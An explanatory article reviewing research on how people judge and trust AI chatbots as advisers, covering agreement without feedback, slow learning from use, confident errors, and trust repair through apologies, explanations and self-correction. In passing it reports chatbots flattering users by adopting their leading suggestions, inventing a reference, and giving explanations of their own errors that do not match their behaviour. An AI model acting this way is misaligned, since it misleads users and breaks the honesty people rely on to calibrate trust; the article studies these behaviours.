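### Can people judge an adviser without feedback?

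Earlier research on advice was more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisers gain and lose a reputation. According to Jones and colleagues, participants in this research estimated the years of historical events and could recognise poor advisers even without being told the correct year. For example, someone who suggests 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution is plainly not a good source. A choice between two options reveals much less about an adviser, because a wrong answer can't be far off in the way a date can.

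People can also go by how often an adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why this can work. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. On questions with two options, they will agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

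A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. The person can therefore tell which adviser is better without being told the correct answers, although a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. The method is more accurate if the person gives more weight to agreement on questions they feel sure about.

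Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people who judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers with recorded human voices each advised every participant about 100 times. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers.

The formula also shows that the method fails if the person is only guessing (*a* = 0.5), because every adviser then agrees with them half the time, however accurate it is. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues got 49% of the original 30 questions right, so agreement would have taught them almost nothing. The researchers had also fixed agreement at half of the first four conversations for every adviser. The uninformative agreement and the small number of conversations probably explain much of the difference from the earlier results. Many chatbot users are in a similar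 position.

Agreement can mislead people when an adviser shares their mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung created some advisers that tended to be wrong on the same questions as the participant. Without feedback, people's stated trust depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how accurate it was. A chatbot can mislead users in the same way by adopting their suggestions, which small models did very readily in the tests described earlier. Someone who asks leading questions may conclude that the chatbot is reliable because it keeps confirming what they already believe.

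People may also choose advisers this way. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between two computer-generated advisers after trying both. Across nine experiments with 360 people, participants could recognise accurate advice without feedback, but also leaned towards advisers that agreed with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other more agreeable, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, their preferences varied widely.

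But feedback doesn't always lead to much better decisions. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants could revise each prediction after seeing a statistical model's. Telling them the actual outcomes increased their trust in the model more reliably than explaining how it worked, but improved their predictions only modestly. With feedback, some people revised their predictions past the model's and others revised away from it, so they lost part of the benefit of good advice.

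### Why does everyday use teach people so little?

In the experiments with feedback, people learned the correct answer within minutes and could be sure of it. Jones and colleagues point out that this is rare outside the laboratory. People can still check some answers quickly, for example by seeing whether the bus comes or whether a spreadsheet formula gives a sensible total or an error message.

Other outcomes take months or years to become clear. A person who follows a chatbot's advice about a pension may not know for decades whether it was good, and by then the original answer may be gone. Outcomes can also have many causes. If an applicant rewrites a CV on a chatbot's advice and gets no interviews, the advice may have been bad, or there may have been two hundred other candidates. Some questions, such as why a friend stopped calling, never get a clear answer.

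People also don't get feedback on a representative sample of answers. They are most likely to discover errors that cause an obvious problem, such as when a museum the chatbot said was open is closed. They may never discover that a date in a story they told at dinner was wrong, so they can easily count the chatbot's answer as correct.

People would learn slowly even from perfect feedback, because current chatbots are usually right. Suppose someone wants to know whether a chatbot answers a certain kind of question correctly 95% or 85% of the time, and at first considers both equally likely. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 95% by only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. After ten correct answers in a row, the odds are about three to one. The person needs 27 in a row to be 95% sure that the higher rate is the true one. A single error divides the odds by three (0.15 ÷ 0.05), which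 cancels the evidence from about ten correct answers.

If the user finds out the truth about only one answer in ten, getting those 27 confirmed answers takes around 270 questions. The questions must all be of the same kind, because the user can infer little about a chatbot's reliability on tax law from its good record on recipes. The company may also replace the model before the user has finished learning how reliable it is, as happened to Jones and colleagues between their third and fourth experiments.

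The difference between 95% and 85% accuracy is still worth knowing. For the £5 check in the earlier example, an error rate of 15% instead of 5% lowers the break-even stake from £125 to about £42. A user who can't tell which error rate their chatbot has will check too much or too little when the stake is between those two amounts.

### How does trust change over days and weeks?

Trust can rise with use even when people get little feedback. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship, where good advice may take weeks to show results. Some participants used a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations or their answers to a long questionnaire, while others used one with no information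 about them.

In all the groups, people found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the days went by, and they reported taking more of its advice. The increases were small, about 0.15 standard deviations per session for competence and 0.12 for usefulness. Competence ratings rose just as fast for the chatbot that knew nothing about its users, which suggests that familiarity was enough to raise them. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change, so participants weren't simply giving higher scores for everything.

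Some of the increase in trust may have been justified, since people could have become better at explaining what they needed. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the advice, so the study can't show whether people's trust came closer to matching it. In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. If that lasted, they would have fewer chances to hear that the chatbot was wrong.

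*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, over three waves of surveys, people rated AI as increasingly reliable but became more doubtful about the safety of their data. The systems may have improved between waves, so the higher reliability ratings need not be a mistake.

Programming should be one of the easiest areas to learn from experience in, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it before. The researchers surveyed the students' trust in Copilot before a lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, right after it, and again after a 10-day project in which the students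 added a feature to a large existing program.

Average trust rose over the whole period, but during the project it rose for 39.4% of students and fell for 36.6%. Students whose trust rose mentioned seeing Copilot produce correct code, while those whose trust fell often pointed to incorrect suggestions. After the project, many stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work and do some tasks by hand. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how often Copilot was right for each student, so some of these opposite changes could both have been reasonable. Students who gave it easy tasks would have seen it succeed at quite different rates from those who gave it hard ones.

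## How is trust in an AI adviser lost, and can it be rebuilt?

People who notice that a chatbot is wrong usually trust it less. How much less depends on when the error happened, how sure the chatbot sounded and what kind of mistake it made. The chatbot may then apologise, explain the error or correct it, which researchers call trust repair. This can restore trust without making the next answer more likely to be right, so evidence that trust recovers doesn't show that the recovery is justified.

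### Do people turn against a machine that errs?

Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about whether people like taking advice from machines. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school and predicted how well real past students had done. A statistical model predicted the same results more accurately. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

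Across studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. The researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, and argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who takes a slow detour on a hunch will probably think little of it, but may stop using a satnav that suggested the same detour.

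By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating numbers from a picture and predicting which songs would become popular.

Both findings can be true because they mostly describe different moments. People may welcome an algorithm's advice until they see it fail, and then pull back. Logg and colleagues point out that an influential paper, evidently the one on algorithm aversion, is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though others often cite it as if it described how much people use algorithms in general. Jones and colleagues' results fit this account, since GPT-5 persuaded most people at the first meeting but did only slightly better than human advisers after a mixed record.

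Trust in an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In most of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose between the model and their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own estimate. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists further reasons for aversion, including high-risk decisions and tasks that seem subjective.

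In the first of the 2015 studies, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, which may have made its mistakes harder to tolerate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. A chatbot's user can always edit the answer, so an error may drive away fewer people than the early studies suggest.

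### Confident errors

An error damages trust more when the adviser seemed sure. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions about made-up situations, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned whether they were correct.

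In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right than when it was wrong. A second group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet less on average than the control group (5 cents against 7) and judged the AI's answers less accurately (78% of judgements correct against 89%).

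A third group saw the AI give five right answers with only 10–40% confidence. Their bets also fell, but by less. A chatbot may therefore lose some trust by being too cautious, though not as much as by being too confident. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, too, confident errors reduced trust somewhat more.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied how many confident errors the AI made. The table shows what happened once the AI's confidence was a useful guide again.

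| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single error had no clear effect on bets. With more errors, the effect grew until about the fifth and then levelled off, although earnings kept falling. After nine errors, people judged only 72% of the answers correctly up to question 40, compared with 92% in the group that saw no errors. They had apparently learned to ignore or distrust the confidence scores and needed time to unlearn that habit.

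A high bet shows trust in the confidence score as a guide, not acceptance of the answer, because a participant could bet ten cents that the answer was wrong. People who have stopped believing a chatbot's "I'm sure" may also stop believing its "I'm not sure". If "I'm not sure" is a good warning, they would then be ignoring useful information.

### Early errors and invented facts

An early error should reduce trust more than a late one if a person has little else to go on. Suppose someone has no idea how accurate a chatbot is and considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *s* right answers out of *n*, the chance that the next one is right is

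(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next answer is right by adding one right and one wrong answer to the record. After two right answers, the estimate is 75%. If the third answer is wrong, it falls to 60%, a drop of 15 percentage points. If the first 17 answers are right and the 18th is wrong, it falls only from about 95% to 90%. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) cites earlier research in which early mistakes reduced trust more than later ones. Some of that effect may be people reasoning well from a short record.

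The kind of error also matters. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation because of a time zone mistake. In another, it cited an article that didn't exist. In a third, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice after she said she liked solving problems and working in teams.

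People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the invented article or the biased advice. They didn't report significantly more anger about any one error, so the difference in trust seems to come from what each error implies about the chatbot's other answers. A time-zone mistake has an ordinary cause and an obvious limit, whereas a chatbot that invents a reference could invent anything, so a reader who has seen it happen has good reason to check the next reference. However, the researchers compared only one example of each kind of error and did not vary how much harm the error caused.

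### Errors people can see

None of this happens unless people notice the error, and the survey by Ryser and colleagues suggested that they mostly notice errors that sound wrong.

Pareek and colleagues tested how visible errors affect trust in answers that people can't judge. They had 300 people work with a simulated AI that identified either shapes or animals. Half of the items were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. The rest were obscure animals or invented shapes, such as a "pyrangle". Participants could nearly always tell whether the AI was right about the familiar items, but did no better than chance on the others.

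The AI identified 80% of the first ten items correctly, 20% of the next ten, and 80% of the last ten. After the second ten, participants' average trust had fallen from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The drop was small given that the AI had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong, perhaps because participants could see only half of its mistakes.

People used familiar items to test the AI's reliability on unfamiliar ones. Their odds of accepting its answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. This test works well when a system is equally accurate on both, as the simulated AI was. It could mislead chatbot users, because language models learn often-repeated facts best. Someone who tests a chatbot with questions about famous battles will probably see it do well, and may then trust it too much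 on the opening hours of a small battlefield museum.

Sometimes people learn of an error only because someone else corrects it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI that corrects a human adviser. In the simulation, 157 people played students who got help with a course schedule. In some versions, the adviser missed that the student had chosen an invalid course. An AI assistant then caught the mistake, either because the adviser asked it to check or because it monitored the conversation automatically. In other versions, the adviser worked without AI and found the mistake by consulting a rule book. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

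The mistake still lowered trust in the adviser. Without AI, people rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 when there had been no mistake and 64 when there had been one. When the adviser called on the AI, the ratings were 83 and 67. People trusted the AI no more after it had caught a mistake than when it had found nothing to correct.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction shows both that the process can recover from errors and that the adviser needed correcting. Participants mostly responded to the second. The penalty for the adviser looked smaller with automatic monitoring, but the difference was not reliable. The AI was also right whenever it intervened and never showed how it had found the mistake, so participants had little basis for a new opinion of the AI.

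### Does trust recover when the answers improve?

Trust can return without an apology or explanation if the adviser starts to give good answers again. But regaining trust seems to take longer than losing it. In the game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people who had seen five confident errors bet no more over the last 20 questions than they had before, although the AI's confidence scores had been reliable since the 16th question.

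In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (2025), Martell, Baweja and Dreslin showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was answered wrongly. After each question, participants rated how reliable the answer was and how much they trusted the model. Trust fell immediately after the error and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. People apparently saw that the answers were good again well before they trusted the model again, and some expressed distrust that lasted to the end.

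The recovery followed a logarithmic curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. On such a curve, trust rises as much between the first and fourth right answers after an error as between the fourth and sixteenth. The flattening may be reasonable. By the earlier formula, someone who knew that every answer after the third was right would return from 60% to 75% after three more questions, but would need all of the remaining 14 to reach 91%. The formula doesn't explain why trust lagged so far behind people's own ratings of the answers.

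Martell and colleagues also tried to speed up the recovery. Some participants saw confidence scores, some saw an explanation of what the system could do, and some could give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well in all three groups. Because every participant received one of these measures, the result could mean that all three helped equally or that none helped.

### What does a message add?

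Testing whether a repair message works requires comparing people who see it with people who don't, while the adviser performs equally well for both. Pareek and colleagues did this with five groups, four of which saw a message between the AI's bad phase and its final good phase. In one group the AI apologised, in another it denied responsibility, in a third it promised to do better, and in a fourth it announced a technical update to its model. The fifth group saw no message. The AI's last ten identifications were equally accurate for all five groups.

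Without a message, better answers restored only part of the lost trust. The table shows how much higher or lower trust was at the end with each message than with no message, on the seven-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.7* | +0.7* |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

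Only the announcement of an update led to clearly higher trust than silence, and it raised trust above its level before the errors. The apology led to significantly higher trust than the denial, but its small advantage over silence could be due to chance. Participants' comments help explain these differences. A technical change gave them a reason to expect better answers, but several doubted that a machine could mean a promise. Some found the denial deceptive because they had just watched the AI make the errors.

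An explanation may need time to work. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy". The others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. After that, the game was the same for everyone.

| Trust in the robot (1–10) | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
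|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but by the end the players who had read it trusted the robot nearly as much as before. The other players regained about two points just by playing on, so further good experience accounts for a large part of the recovery in both groups. The explanation seems to have helped people interpret that experience. The study was small, and the robot had refused for a good reason instead of making a mistake, so its explanation was true, which may not be the case when a chatbot explains a false answer.

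Admitting mistakes also helped in a task with real objects. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with guidance from a language-model chat assistant. People trusted the assistant significantly more when it openly told them about its mistakes than when it did nothing to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. Someone building a car will often discover a wrong instruction anyway when the bricks don't fit, so an assistant that stays silent loses trust for the mistake and possibly for the silence too.

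### Apologies and explanations

Chatbots apologise readily, but a plain "I'm sorry" is not what people like best. After each of the three errors in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants chose the reply they preferred from pairs. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry". An empathic one also acknowledged the inconvenience or harm to Alice, and an explanatory one gave a cause for the error. All three ended with the same correction.

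Across 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and liked rote ones least. But for the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because an explanation that blamed the training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented article, they had no clear preference. When people chose the rote apology, 61% of the reasons they gave were that it was short and direct.

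These preferences between messages don't measure trust, and the best-liked apology might not lead to the best decisions. For example, in all three versions of the invented article case, the chatbot followed its apology with another reference, and Alice accepted it at once. The reference was real, but Alice had just caught the chatbot making one up and couldn't tell from the apology whether this one was any better.

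Two experiments on customer service measured trust. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, had 357 people use a simulated online shop's chatbot, which either misunderstood their request or failed to understand it at all. Trust was higher when the chatbot apologized, explained how it had read the request, or offered alternative options than when it attempted no repair. It was not significantly higher when the chatbot asked the customer to help find the error. People may dislike having to do the repair themselves, although with a factual question the chatbot could need their help to find the error.

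A later experiment by the same researchers, with 261 people, also looked at what users did next. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, human-like methods such as an apology restored trust about as well as the explanations and options did. But significantly more people kept using the chatbot after the explanations and options, a difference that a questionnaire about trust would not have shown.

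Whether people keep using a chatbot is a better measure of reliance than how much they say they trust it, but it doesn't show whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The explanations and options may also have helped customers get their complaints understood. A customer who can see that the chatbot recognized "jeans" and "missing" can rephrase the complaint, and one who can choose from a list may not need to. An apology for a wrong historical date gives the user no similar help unless it includes a source or a correction the user can check.

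### Should a chatbot correct itself?

A chatbot keeps more trust if it corrects its own error than if another source does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later learned of the error from Drew itself, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

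| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief (seven-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount, but people thought better of Drew when it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee describe this as preserving Drew's credibility. They measured credibility only once, at the end, so the experiment shows that the groups differed by about 0.8 points, but not how much trust anyone lost or regained. The statistics also appear to cover only about 102 of the 120 people.

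The result resembles what happened to the human adviser in the study by Kim and colleagues. When a correction comes from outside, people learn that the adviser was wrong but not that the adviser can recognise its own mistakes. Some of Drew's users also reinterpreted its earlier friendliness, and one felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" an intention to lie.

Among the people Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their belief more. There was no such link in the other two groups. Sen and Lee conclude that designers should build rapport because it makes later corrections more effective. But rapport may also make the original error more convincing, as a warm tone seemed to do in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

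Drew's self-correction worked because the researchers knew which claim was false and had scripted the correction, but a real chatbot has to find the error first. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reviews research showing that language models have limited success at correcting themselves without outside feedback. One study it describes found that stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because their remaining errors were harder to correct. Users will therefore mostly see a chatbot correct itself after they object, when it may be giving up a right answer.

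Participants also drew generally incorrect conclusions from the correction. One said it showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but a correction in one conversation doesn't usually carry over to the next, so a chatbot may give the same wrong answer again.

### When is it good for trust to recover?

If an apology restores trust without making a chatbot more accurate, people accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. Suppose a person who has just caught an error accepts 60% of the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, and an apology raises this to 90% for both. Under-reliance, the share of right answers rejected, then falls from 40% to 10%, while over-reliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises from 60% to 90%. The table shows the result for 100 answers.

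| Chatbot's accuracy | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 |

With the 90% accurate chatbot, the apology does more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for the dose of a medicine but is unlikely to be for a film recommendation. With the 50% accurate chatbot, the apology does more harm than good whenever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. The same apology can therefore help or harm users, and they can't tell which from its wording.

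One reason to rebuild trust is that people who abandon a mostly accurate adviser also lose out. In the game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people who saw the AI make five confident errors later earned about a quarter less than those who saw none, even though the AI had become just as useful to both groups. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants gave up bonus money by choosing the weaker forecaster. For someone who would otherwise guess, lasting distrust of a chatbot after a single mistake may do more harm than the mistake did.

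*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) treats apologies as one way to manage trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that a "good enough" level of trust, at which people and robots can keep working together, may be more realistic than a return to the old level and carry less risk of overtrust.

By that standard, the most effective message in the study by Pareek and colleagues is also the most worrying. People who read about a model update trusted the AI more at the end than at the start, although it was right 80% of the time both times and had performed terribly in between. The AI did improve after the message, so the message moved trust in the right direction. But the researchers didn't test it with an AI that stayed bad. A company could show the same message after a change that didn't improve answers to the user's kind of question.

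Errors that users can see would limit the harm of trusting an AI too much after it apologizes. One participant began to trust the AI again after its apology, then lost that trust when it failed to identify a cow. In a chat about tax or medicine, the user may be unable to see the next error, and then won't learn that their restored trust was too high.

What a chatbot says after a mistake is more useful if it changes what people expect from particular kinds of answer. If it says "I generated that reference without checking that it exists", the user has a reason to look up the next reference but can still trust the chatbot to translate a letter. An apology such as "I'm so sorry for the frustration" doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. This may be a better reason to favour explanations than the fact that people tend to prefer them.

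The explanation also has to be true, and a chatbot's explanation of its own error may not be. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared models' explanations of their errors with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that they did not always match. For example, a model might attribute a mistake to misreading a detail, yet make the same mistake when the detail is clear. A user who believed the explanation would check the wrong thing.
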